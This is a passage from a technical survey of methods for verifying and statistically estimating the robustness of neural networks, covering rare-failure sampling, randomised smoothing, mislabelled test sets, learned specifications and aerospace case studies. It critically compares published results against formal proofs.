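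If Q holds everywhere, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero therefore means "smaller than the minimum", so readers need to know the minimum.

The method also depends on the number of random steps in stage 4. With too few, the copies stay close to their parents and may miss a separate pocket of failures. In tests with small photographs, Webb and colleagues needed more steps than with handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. For a network with about 2 million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two, and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of about an hour.

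### A hypothesis test for rare failures

Often the carmaker does not need to know p, only whether it is below a limit. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn this question into a hypothesis test. The user chooses a critical probability and a significance level, which limits the chance of wrongly certifying a network whose failure probability is above the critical one. The test then proceeds in small steps:

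1. Draw N inputs from D. N can be as small as two.
2. Find the input that is furthest from breaking Q and make its value of v the new level.
3. Replace it with a copy of one of the others, moved at random t times without falling below the level.
4. If even the lowest value of v is above zero, stop and refuse the certificate. The remaining inputs are counterexamples.
5. If this has not happened after m steps, certify the network.

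The main calculation is how large m has to be. If the failure probability is p, the number of steps needed to reach the failures varies from run to run around an average of

N × ln(1/p)

and follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For N = 2 and p = 10⁻³⁰, the average is 138 and the standard deviation about 12. To leave at most a 1% chance that a network with this failure probability lasts all m steps, m should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, or 166. Tit and colleagues give the exact value as 167. With 40 moves per step, the test needs fewer than 7,000 runs of the network, while plain sampling would need 3 × 10³⁰.

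The error formula assumes that each replacement is independent of the remaining inputs, which is only approximately true. Tit and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as t grows, but they do not say how large t must be for a particular network, so the 1% is less certain than the formula suggests.

The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, also uses the network's gradients, which indicate how each input value affects the output.

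### How the estimates compare with proofs

Because these statistical methods use the same P and Q as a verifier, researchers can compare their results with the verifier's. Webb and colleagues did this with a small, six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already settled 500 properties of the network, finding counterexamples to 172 and proving that the other 328 had none. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for each of the 328. Plain sampling, with 10 billion draws per property, found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Each of those eight runs supports only an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the failure probability.

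Tit and colleagues compared their test with the verifier ERAN on 225 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰:

| | ERAN certified | ERAN did not certify | ERAN failed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Test found violations | 0 | 103 | 4 |

The test certified everything that ERAN did. It also supplied counterexamples for the four undecided cases in the bottom row. Tit and colleagues say the nine cases in the top row are false certificates, which they attribute to a critical probability that was still too high.

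That explanation is hard to accept for networks with only five inputs. If the inputs are uniform, a block with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span one ten-billionth of each input's range, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit numbers can represent. Unless the violations lie on an extremely thin sheet, it seems more likely that the sampler, using two inputs with 40 moves per step, never reached the region containing them. The test gave the same nine answers in all ten repetitions, so repeating a sampler with the same settings does not necessarily reveal its mistakes.

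On handwritten digits, Tit and colleagues compared their test with DeepPoly, which is sound but incomplete. The critical probability was 10⁻³⁵:

| ε | Proven robust by DeepPoly | Certified by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 85% |

Every image DeepPoly certifies is robust, and every robust image passes the test, so the true share of robust images lies between the two columns. At ε = 0.10 the columns differ by 63 percentage points. Some of the images in this gap are robust, but DeepPoly's bounds are too loose to prove it. Others have counterexamples that random noise would almost never produce. Only a complete verifier could tell the two groups apart, and it might run out of time.

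Webb and colleagues found a similar gap on 50 digits when they compared their estimates with certificates from a bounding method. The certificates for ε = 0.2 and 0.3 needed too much memory to compute. The estimates, however, showed that training the network to resist changes of up to 0.1 also improved its robustness at 0.2, while its robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training.

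The hypothesis test also runs on much larger networks. On two standard photograph classifiers, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, it averaged about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per image. For one of these networks, it certified 81 of 100 images at ε = 0.02 and 59 at ε = 0.06. There is no formal result to compare these with, so nobody knows how many of the certified images have counterexamples.

### Counting violations with a solver

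*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) combines a formal solver with random sampling. Its tool, NPAQ, translates the network and its specification into one logical formula and estimates how many inputs satisfy it. NPAQ randomly divides the possible solutions into many small groups, uses a solver to count the solutions in one group, and multiplies that count by the number of groups. If the formula describes violations, the failure probability is the estimated number of violations divided by the number of inputs that meet P, with every input counted equally.

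The user chooses how close the estimate should be to the true count, for instance within a factor of 1.8, and with what confidence. Because the error is limited by a factor rather than a fixed amount, the estimate is zero when the true count is zero and above zero when the true count is one, each with the chosen confidence. Plain sampling cannot tell these cases apart when there are billions of inputs. In a black-and-white image of 100 pixels, there are about 79 million ways to change up to five pixels, and NPAQ can detect a single violation among them.

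This precision limits the size of the networks that NPAQ can handle. Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula, which is generally harder than finding one solution. They tested NPAQ only on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. In one comparison, two networks trained against adversarial examples were less robust than the original network, which a few counterexamples could not have shown.

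### Estimates from a fitted curve

RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, extrapolates from a much smaller sample. For each perturbed image, it records the highest score of any wrong label. It then fits a normal curve to these scores, usually about 1,000 of them, and calculates the share of the curve above a threshold such as 0.6. In one example, the scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so the scores of about 4% of perturbed images should exceed it.

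The threshold relaxes Q so that a wrong label with a score below 0.6 does not count as a failure. Levy and Katz allow this because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. If the car has no such warning, the calculation uses the wrong requirement.

The scores fit a normal curve for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 images in the test set. For most of the others, a mathematical transformation made the scores pass a test of normality. When the transformation failed, RoMA returned no result, which happened for about 10% of the images in one experiment and 18% of the queries in another. The test can only show that 1,000 scores are compatible with a normal curve, although Levy and Katz consider it a guarantee of soundness. A failure rate of one in a billion depends on a part of the curve where there are no scores. Scores between 0 and 1 also cannot follow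 a normal curve exactly, since the curve has no upper limit.

For the two-input network at ε = 0.17, y has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.26 under uniform sampling. A normal curve with these values puts 0.6% of the outputs below zero, although the exact minimum is 0.02 and no failure exists. A test of normality might well reject the curve in this case, but the example still shows that a good description of typical outputs can be wrong about extreme ones. In other cases, the curve can underestimate the probability of failure, which is more dangerous.

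The successor, gRoMA (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), is designed to measure global robustness. It calculates a local score for each of 100 images in a category and averages the scores, leaving out images that the network misclassifies. Here Q is a sensitivity condition that requires the network's score for the correct label to change by less than 0.07. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

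Levy and colleagues conclude that the aeroplane category is significantly more robust, but their error tolerance was 5 percentage points, more than ten times the difference. They use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of a larger error. For 100 scores that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it gives no useful bound on the probability of a 5-point error. The reported probabilities, all below 0.16%, depend on assuming that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean. The aeroplane images also all showed the Airbus A320-200, so the result covers only that model.

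### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* uses sampling to support a claim about every input in a region. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier, g, from an ordinary one, f. To classify a photograph, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).

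Suppose at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies receive the winning label, and p_A is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every input within the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula comes from the worst case. A small shift in the photograph has the most effect when f divides the space with a flat boundary, compared with any other division that gives the winning label to the same share p_A of the noisy copies. With a flat boundary, the winning label keeps its majority until the photograph has moved by R. The proof uses nothing about f except p_A, so the result holds for any f, however large.

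Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound. With 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, the best possible result is that every copy receives the same label. The bound is then

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

which corresponds to about 3.8 standard deviations, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the copies harder for f to recognise.

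For a photograph with 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is about 0.95. Within that radius, an attacker can shift every number by about 0.017 (a little over 4 brightness levels out of 255) or shift a single number by almost its full range.

The two-input network's boundary lies 0.221 from the reference input and is nearly flat in that area. With σ = 0.1, about 98.7% of noisy copies receive class A, and the formula also gives 0.221. After allowing for the uncertainty in estimating that percentage from 100,000 samples, the certified radius would typically be about 0.218.

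Randomised smoothing therefore has a written P and Q, specifying that "for every x′ within R of x, g(x′) = g(x)". The claim still covers every such x′, and sampling is used only to estimate p_A. The 99.9% confidence refers to the procedure, which produces a false certificate in at most one run in a thousand. If the carmaker certifies 10,000 photographs this way, up to ten certificates could be false on average.

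The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g. The original f may still have a counterexample right next to the photograph, if it is rare enough for the other copies to outvote it. The car benefits from the guarantee only if it runs g, which requires running f many times for each photograph, and the vote in the car can still go wrong by chance. The mathematics also fixes the type of perturbation. A radius in straight-line distance covers small changes of every kind, but fog or a five-degree rotation usually changes a photograph by much more than that radius.

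### Testing the ISO/IEC description

ISO/IEC describes failure-probability methods as not sound but able to explore the entire input space. The nine false certificates for ACAS Xu support the first part of this description, as long as "certified" means that no counterexample exists. A correct sampling procedure can guarantee the weaker claim that p is below a limit, with a known chance of error. Any counterexample it finds is certain, whereas a sound but incomplete verifier gives certainty when it reports that none exists.

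The second part is overstated, because samples cover only a tiny fraction of a large input space. When the two-input network's inputs vary together, a sampler cannot reach most of the square.

Sampling gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the input space. The limit is 3/n whether the input has two numbers or 150,000. ISO/IEC probably has this advantage in mind, but the bound concerns the share of failures under D and holds even if the samples cover little of the space.

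ISO/IEC also contrasts these methods with targeted tests such as CheckList, in which "the perturbation is known in advance". But the draft's two examples, the methods of Webb and colleagues and Tit and colleagues, both need a P that defines the perturbation and a Q that defines a violation before sampling starts, so the contrast does not apply to them. They also need the distribution D, and ISO/IEC requires a critical probability for a pass or fail verdict, so the engineer must specify more than a verifier would require.

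## Wrong expectations, and specifications derived from data

Neither a verifier nor a sampler can detect a mistake in any part of a specification, because both take P and Q as given. A wrong Q can make a good network fail, as with the keep-right sign. It can also let a bad network pass, in which case the verifier returns a valid proof that the network gives the wrong answers Q specifies.

### A proof that covered the wrong digits

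A specification of local robustness assumes that no change to the input within ε alters the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tests this assumption on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The paper constructs *invariance-based adversarial examples*, images that people label differently from the original although the network's answer stays the same. In an ordinary adversarial example, the network's answer changes even though the right answer does not.

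A program made most of the images. To alter an 8, for example, the program takes training images of other digits, shifts and rotates them slightly, and selects the one closest to the 8. It then alters the 8 to bring it closer to that image, within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

One version limited the number of pixels that could change. The others let every pixel change, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and the black background can brighten to 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so given two different digits, no network could keep the right label for both.

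Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| Limit on the change | Altered by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| number of pixels (26 on average in successful cases) | program | 55% |
| brightness, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| brightness, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| brightness, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| brightness, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

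Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling does not explain these results.

Other researchers had already proved that a particular network gives the test-set label for 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of them, but its label matched the people's for only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, its label matched theirs for 12%, about the rate expected from guessing.

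The proof is correct, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. The mistake is in P, which included images of other digits even though Q required the old answer for them. The 12% figure does not estimate how the network would perform in use, because the researcher designed those images to expose the problem. But the certificate is meant to hold even for the worst image in the region, so it is fair to test it with images designed this way.

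Making a network more robust in the formal sense made this fault worse. Among the program's images with a limit of 0.4 and a new label, an ordinary network matched the people's labels on 51%, while five networks designed or trained for robustness matched them on 8% to 27%. Their accuracy on the normal test set did not reveal this, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened and the test set contains nothing like the altered images.

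A smaller ε reduces the problem, but then P omits many harmless changes. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white, a change of nearly 1, but nobody would read the digit differently. A perfect measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always placed an image closer to others of the same digit than to any image of a different digit, one could classify every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

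The experiment covers only handwritten digits, which at the time were the only image task for which researchers could train networks to withstand such large changes. Photographs can have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16 brightness levels out of 255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. The road-sign benchmark in the verifier competition allows changes of up to 15 levels. Before relying on a proof at that setting, the carmaker should have someone try to turn one sign into another within the limit.

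### Counterexamples that people would accept

The 2025 workshop paper *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, studies the opposite error. One of its digits is labelled 0 but also looks like a 6. When a slight change to the image changes the network's answer from 0 to 6, the verifier α,β-CROWN correctly reports a violation of the specification, although a person might accept either answer. This differs from an incomplete verifier's false alarms because the network's answer really does change.

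The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with three networks for each dataset and ε set to 0.03 or 0.05. No expert could examine the thousands of counterexamples, so the researchers used an ensemble of other classifiers to approximate an expert's judgment, nine for digits and thirteen for photographs. Any label that about 30% of the ensemble chose for an image counted as acceptable. By this test, 5.7% of the counterexamples for digits and 3.4% of those for photographs were false positives. The paper's headline figures, 6.9% and 1.95%, match the results for only one network and one ε in each dataset.

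The ensemble is a poor substitute for human inspection. For one network in each collection, Afzal and colleagues inspected the counterexamples themselves. Their counts imply 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples for digits, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%), and the ensemble had missed 44 of the 79. For photographs, the counts imply 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, and the ensemble had missed 27 of the 35.

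They then replaced Q with a more tolerant condition that accepts any label the ensemble gave the original image. For the digit network, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%. Afzal and colleagues conclude that ordinary local robustness can be too strict. Yet the number of images for which the verifier found a proof rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993. It still found a counterexample for nearly all the others, and people regarded most of these as real mistakes. At these small values of ε, the wrong expectation mainly affected which counterexample the engineer saw.

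### Wrong labels in test sets

A test on labelled data needs no ε, but its right answers come from people, who make mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such mistakes in ten widely used test sets. A program first flagged items for which a trained network gave another label a much higher probability. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item (only a sample in the two largest sets) and saw both the given label and the program's suggestion. If fewer than three of the five supported the given label, the item counted as an error. The workers confirmed errors in about half of the flagged items they reviewed, which gives an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets.

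| Test set | Contents | Items | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 50 million | 10.12% |

"Error" is a broad term here. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, only 1,428 had a clear alternative label. In 597 cases both labels fitted, for instance because the photograph showed two objects. In the rest, neither label fitted or the workers did not agree.

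The paper revises the ImageNet figure upwards. Experts examined 1,934 ImageNet photographs, including one unflagged photograph from each class, and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones. The program had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, so Northcutt and colleagues add about 14 points and put the true rate closer to 20%. More than half of this addition consists of photographs that both labels fit, where the given label is incomplete rather than false.

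Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks on the whole test set, but it almost reversed their ranking on the 1,428 photographs with a clear new label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes and so score higher when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

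Part of the reversal may come from how the photographs were chosen and relabelled. A medium-sized network, ResNet-50, had flagged them and suggested the new labels, which probably favours networks that resemble it. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. The result still shows that a network can score higher on a test set by reproducing mistakes in the labels. By the paper's estimate, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in corrected accuracy if the share of photographs with such wrong labels rose from 2.9% to 9%.

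Wrong labels matter most to a robustness test when they are more common in the abnormal data. Suppose the carmaker's network reads 92% of signs correctly in clear air and 88% in fog, a true drop of 4 points. People also find signs harder to read in fog, so suppose that 1% of the clear photographs and 6% of the foggy ones have wrong labels. If the network never makes the same mistake as the labeller, its measured accuracy is about 91.1% in clear air and 82.7% in fog. The measured drop is 8.4 points, so the wrong labels make the network fail a test that allows a drop of at most 5 points. If the network has learned to make the same mistakes as the labeller, the test counts them as correct answers.

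When a script generates formal specifications from a test set, the specifications inherit the set's label errors. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, at least 54 specifications would be based on a doubtful label.

### Finding a mistake that nobody wrote down

Test sets often record labels without stating the rule behind them, so a reviewer has to audit the items one by one. Workers averaged five seconds per judgement, and checking the 5,440 flagged ImageNet photographs took about 38 hours of work. Experts needed 67 seconds per judgement, so having two experts judge the whole set would take about 1,860 hours of work. They would still have no stated rule to settle disagreements, and in the study by Northcutt and colleagues, the experts initially disagreed on 23% of the photographs.

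Omissions are even harder to find. Checking every label in a set of foggy photographs would not reveal whether its makers left out sleet on purpose, and nor would anything else in the set.

People can check a written condition much faster. Anyone who reads "ε = 0.4" can work out that white strokes may fade to 0.6 and black areas may brighten to 0.4. The condition also defines a region that a program or a person can search for the worst case. Tramèr and colleagues found their altered digits this way.

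A written expectation can still be wrong. Published work stated the value of 0.4, and many researchers considered robust digit recognition nearly solved. Because the requirement was written down, it could be checked against what people see, but it took 40 people looking at altered images to show how often it was wrong.

### Data as specification

Many verification studies use labelled examples and small regions around them as the only statement of correct behaviour, which avoids defining the task. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this *data as specification*. They argue that such a specification is overfitted because it describes little beyond the collected examples.

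Their evidence comes from distances between MNIST images. For every digit, even the two most similar images with the same label are much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verifier competition. An engineer could therefore prove local robustness around every training image without covering a single test image. A large enough ε would cover the test images, but counterexamples appear well below that value. One training image of a 1 had an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, closer than the test image the researchers wanted to cover. A large region may also contain other digits, according to the results of Tramèr and colleagues.

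A proof about inputs near old photographs therefore provides little direct assurance about a new photograph from the road. It can still help engineers compare networks or rule out an attack on a known image. To cover new inputs, they need a P that is more than a box around an example, and several groups have tried to learn one.

### Neuron activation patterns

Geng and colleagues define P using the network's internal values. A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A *neuron activation pattern* lists some units that must be active and others that must be inactive.

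The two-input network from the section on verifiers shows why this can help. Suppose the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. Then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is positive because the first ReLU is active. The network therefore assigns class A to every input with this pattern, however far it is from any labelled example. The proof covers a huge region, but it excludes the engineer's reference input (0.5, 0.4) because the second ReLU is active there.

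To find a pattern for the digit 1, the program runs the network on the training images with that label. With a setting of δ = 0.99, it includes every unit that is active for at least 99% of them and every unit that is inactive for at least 99%. (This δ has nothing to do with the limit on sensitivity.) The resulting specification is

for every x: x follows the pattern for 1 ⇒ label(x) = 1

A verifier proved this for a network with four layers of 256 units, over the entire input space. The choice of δ determines how many real images the pattern covers:

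| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

The paper's abstract gives 84% as the coverage for MNIST, but this is the figure for the digit 1. At δ = 0.99, the patterns for the other digits cover between 71% and 82% of their test images.

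The proof covers only what the network answers. The evidence that an image with the pattern really shows a 1 is statistical. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits followed the pattern, so by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of images of other digits follow it, for images like those in MNIST. Across all ten patterns at δ = 0.99, 24 test images followed the pattern of a digit other than their label. Geng and colleagues show several such images and argue that the labels are wrong. That may explain some of the 24, but Northcutt and colleagues confirmed only 15 label errors in the whole MNIST test set.

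A pattern can also make a network appear more robust than it is. Geng and colleagues took seven digits with known counterexamples and added the condition "x′ follows the pattern" to P. The verifier could then prove all seven specifications at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.3. The network was the same and the counterexamples still existed, but P no longer included them. To benefit from such a proof, a user has to check each new input against the pattern and have a plan for inputs that do not follow it. For the digit 1, those would include 16% of ordinary test images.

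### Specifications from a decision tree

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derives both P and Q from labelled data, without using the network. It trains a decision tree, which divides the inputs by tests such as x₁ ≤ 0.5. The inputs that reach each final branch form a box, which becomes P. For classification, Q requires the most common label in the box. For regression, Q requires a value within one standard deviation of the box's average. If the values in a box are normally distributed, about 32% of them violate the specification derived from them.

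In one test, the task was to predict a mobile base station's data rate from its four previous values. The human-written rules covered only clear cases, for instance that a steadily rising rate will continue to rise. The researchers checked these rules, the specifications derived from data, and a simple grid of equal boxes against data that they had not used to generate the specifications. In the table, precision is the share of covered measurements that satisfy the specification, and recall measures how much the specifications cover.

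| Source of the specifications | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.6% | 38.9% |
| Decision tree | 71.9% | 99.97% |
| Equal boxes | 77.6% | 99.5% |

The decision tree covers far more than the human rules but is wrong more often. On this task it also does slightly worse overall than the equal boxes, which become impractical when there are many inputs. A system that predicted all these measurements perfectly would still violate the decision tree's specifications in 28% of the cases they cover. The human rules were wrong for about 10% of the cases they covered, so expectations written by people who understand the system can also be wrong.

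Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each specification. With N examples, the true accuracy should be no more than

√(ln(1/0.05) / 2N)

below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. For 50,000 examples, this margin is about 0.55 points. However, "accuracy" here counts every input outside the box as correct. A box that contains 1% of the data and is wrong about all of it has an accuracy of 99%. In a task with 4,096 inputs, all the specifications passed the researchers' check of this guarantee, although 57% of the test items contradicted them. The formula also assumes that someone chose the specification before seeing the data, whereas the program calculates the accuracy on the same data that produced the boxes.

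A verifier can use these boxes directly. Jin and colleagues did so and found a plausible fault in a small network, which predicted a sharp fall in the data rate after four steadily rising values. A person can judge this counterexample from five numbers, which is an advantage of deriving specifications for inputs that are meaningful on their own. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false specifications, and that the guarantees may fail when conditions change.

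### A second network that recognises the condition

Boxes do not help with a requirement such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, never suggest steering far to the left", because nobody can define a bend in terms of pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, let people label road images as showing such a bend or not. They then train a small classifier, h, to recognise the bend from values in one of the last layers of the driving network. The specification becomes

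for every image x: h(x) = 1 ⇒ the network does not suggest far left

The driving network and h share these internal values, so the verifier can skip the millions of pixels and most of the network and analyse only the layers after the shared values. Without bounds on those values, however, it would have to check combinations that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore record the range of each value over the training images, and sometimes also the differences between neighbouring values. The proof covers only what falls within these bounds, so a monitor has to raise a warning whenever they are exceeded while the car is driving.

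They applied this to a network from Audi that suggests where the car should go next, using images from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. Under these assumptions, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far left when h detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, h did little better than chance. The last layers apparently no longer contained that information because the network's output did not depend on it.

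The proof does not cover bends that h misses. Cheng and colleagues call the probability that an image shows such a bend γ (gamma) and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on any bends that h missed in training. γ can be small even when h misses many of the bends, because it is a share of all images. If 2% of images show a strong right-hand bend and h misses half of them, γ is 1%. The guarantee then holds with a probability of 99%, even though the proof does not cover half of the bends. The carmaker would do better to report the share of bends that h misses, and would need labelled images to estimate it. The paper gives no estimate of γ for Audi's network.

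### Images from a generative model

For fog, the difficulty was to find a realistic formula. A generative model, a network that produces images, can take the formula's place. Engineers train it on clear and foggy photographs until it can turn a clear photograph x into a foggy version G(x, z), where z is a short list of numbers that controls the fog. They can then require that

for every z: ‖z‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(G(x, z)) = label(x)

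The verifier treats G and the classifier as one large network. The search stays manageable because only the few numbers in z vary, as in the cGAN benchmark with generated road images.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses learned models of natural variation to train networks, and devotes a separate chapter to certifying robustness against real-world shifts in the data. Generative models often contain S-shaped activation functions, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs, so the chapter's method starts with rough linear bounds and refines them where they produce false counterexamples. Robey reports the average verified radius and solving time for several network types and for different perturbations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

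A proof of this kind covers every image that G can produce within the limit. Whether real fog looks like those images is a statistical question. If the training photographs contained only light mist, G may never produce dense fog, and the proof will not cover it. G may also smear a 3 into an 8, in which case Q requires the wrong label, as it did for the altered digits. Engineers can test for the first problem by taking new foggy photographs and checking how closely G can reproduce each one from a permitted z. To find the second, people have to look at the generated images.

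### Does a learned specification remove the need to write one?

In each of these approaches, the verifier still receives a complete and precise P and Q, so ISO/IEC's statement that formal methods need a detailed specification remains true. The engineer no longer writes every condition, but the correctness of the expectation now depends on the labels, the training images and the weights of the learned component. A person still chooses δ, the depth of the decision tree or the limit on z, and this choice determines how much the specification covers and how often it is wrong.

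Perfecting the learned component would require solving the classification task itself. Geng and colleagues note that a pattern shared by all images of a digit and no others would amount to a perfect classifier. The same is true of the perfect distance measure in the proof by Tramèr and colleagues. A specification learned for the whole task can therefore be expected to make mistakes, possibly on the same inputs as the network being tested.

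Cheng and colleagues' approach is more promising because recognising a bend is easier than deciding where to drive. The carmaker can measure how often a bend detector fails and improve it separately. But if the people who labelled the road images had different ideas of a "strong" bend, the detector has learned a mixture of them, and the proof applies to that mixture.

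## Choosing and combining the methods in safety-critical engineering

The guarantee for Audi's network needed both a proof and labelled images. Engineers on other safety-critical projects also combine methods, because each covers something the others leave out.

### What each method costs and claims

| | Formal proof | Failure-probability estimate | Metamorphic test | Test on labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
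| Written beforehand | P and Q | P, Q, the distribution D and the highest acceptable failure rate | the change to the input, how the outputs should compare, and a pass mark | the domain, the condition under test, the metric and the threshold |
| What a pass means | every input that meets P satisfies Q | under D, failures are rarer than the limit, with a stated confidence | few of the tested changes broke the expected relation | performance fell by less than the threshold |
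| Inputs covered | all that meet P | a sample from D, which supports a claim about D as a whole | the tested items, and similar ones if the sample is representative | the tested items, and similar ones if the sample is representative |
| How cost grows | exponentially in the worst case | in proportion to 1/p with plain sampling, far more slowly with multilevel splitting | with the number of tests | with the number of items to collect and label |
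| Rare failures | found or ruled out, if the verifier finishes | missed if they are too rare for the sample | missed unless the changes provoke them | missed unless someone collected an example |
| If the domain grows | a new proof for the added part | a new D and a new sample | new inputs, and a check that the relation still holds | new data and labels |
| If the network changes | a new proof | a new run | a new run | a new run on the same data |

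Randomised smoothing belongs between the first two columns, because it uses sampling to support a claim about a whole region.

If fog becomes twice as common, a proof about fog still holds, but engineers have to re-estimate the failure probability with a new input distribution D. If retraining changes the weights even slightly, they have to run the verifier again from the start, and it may time out on the new network even though it reached a result on the old one. They can rerun the labelled test more easily, using the same photographs.

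*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, makes two objections to formal verification. The first is that the problem is NP-complete, which the paper says rules out networks of more than a few thousand neurons. That limit no longer holds in general, since verifiers in the 2026 competition settled most instances for some networks with millions of parameters, although the perturbations were small or few inputs varied. The second is that the verifier needs the network's structure and weights. A company that uses someone else's model through an online service usually has neither, so it can only test the model.

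### An estimator of bearing life

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial neural network in the ForMuLA project, whose report appeared in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, or how much longer they will work. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimate, so a bearing may fail in service if it is too long, and the crew replaces a good bearing if it is too short.

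In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) used neural networks that estimate a bearing's life from a time window of condition indicators, which are measurements that reflect the bearing's state. They turned requirements such as stability and monotonicity into mathematical properties and released the properties with the trained networks and test data.

Stability means something slightly different here. An estimate in hours almost always moves a little when the input changes, so the requirement has to be a limit on the movement, which is a sensitivity specification in the terms used earlier. It could read

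for every Z: |zₖₜ − xₖₜ| ≤ α|xₖₜ| for the chosen values, and zₖₜ = xₖₜ for the others ⇒ |f(Z) − f(X)| ≤ δ

Kaulen and colleagues report that in the version for the verifier competition, the perturbation ranges from 5% to 40% and affects between 2 and 16 inputs. A window of 400 values contains 79,800 possible pairs of inputs, and a proof for one pair does not cover the others.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes a similar requirement for networks that stand in for another model. Each output fᵢ has its own lower limit lᵢ and upper limit uᵢ, and each input may change by 5% of its value. The verifier then has to bound a single number:

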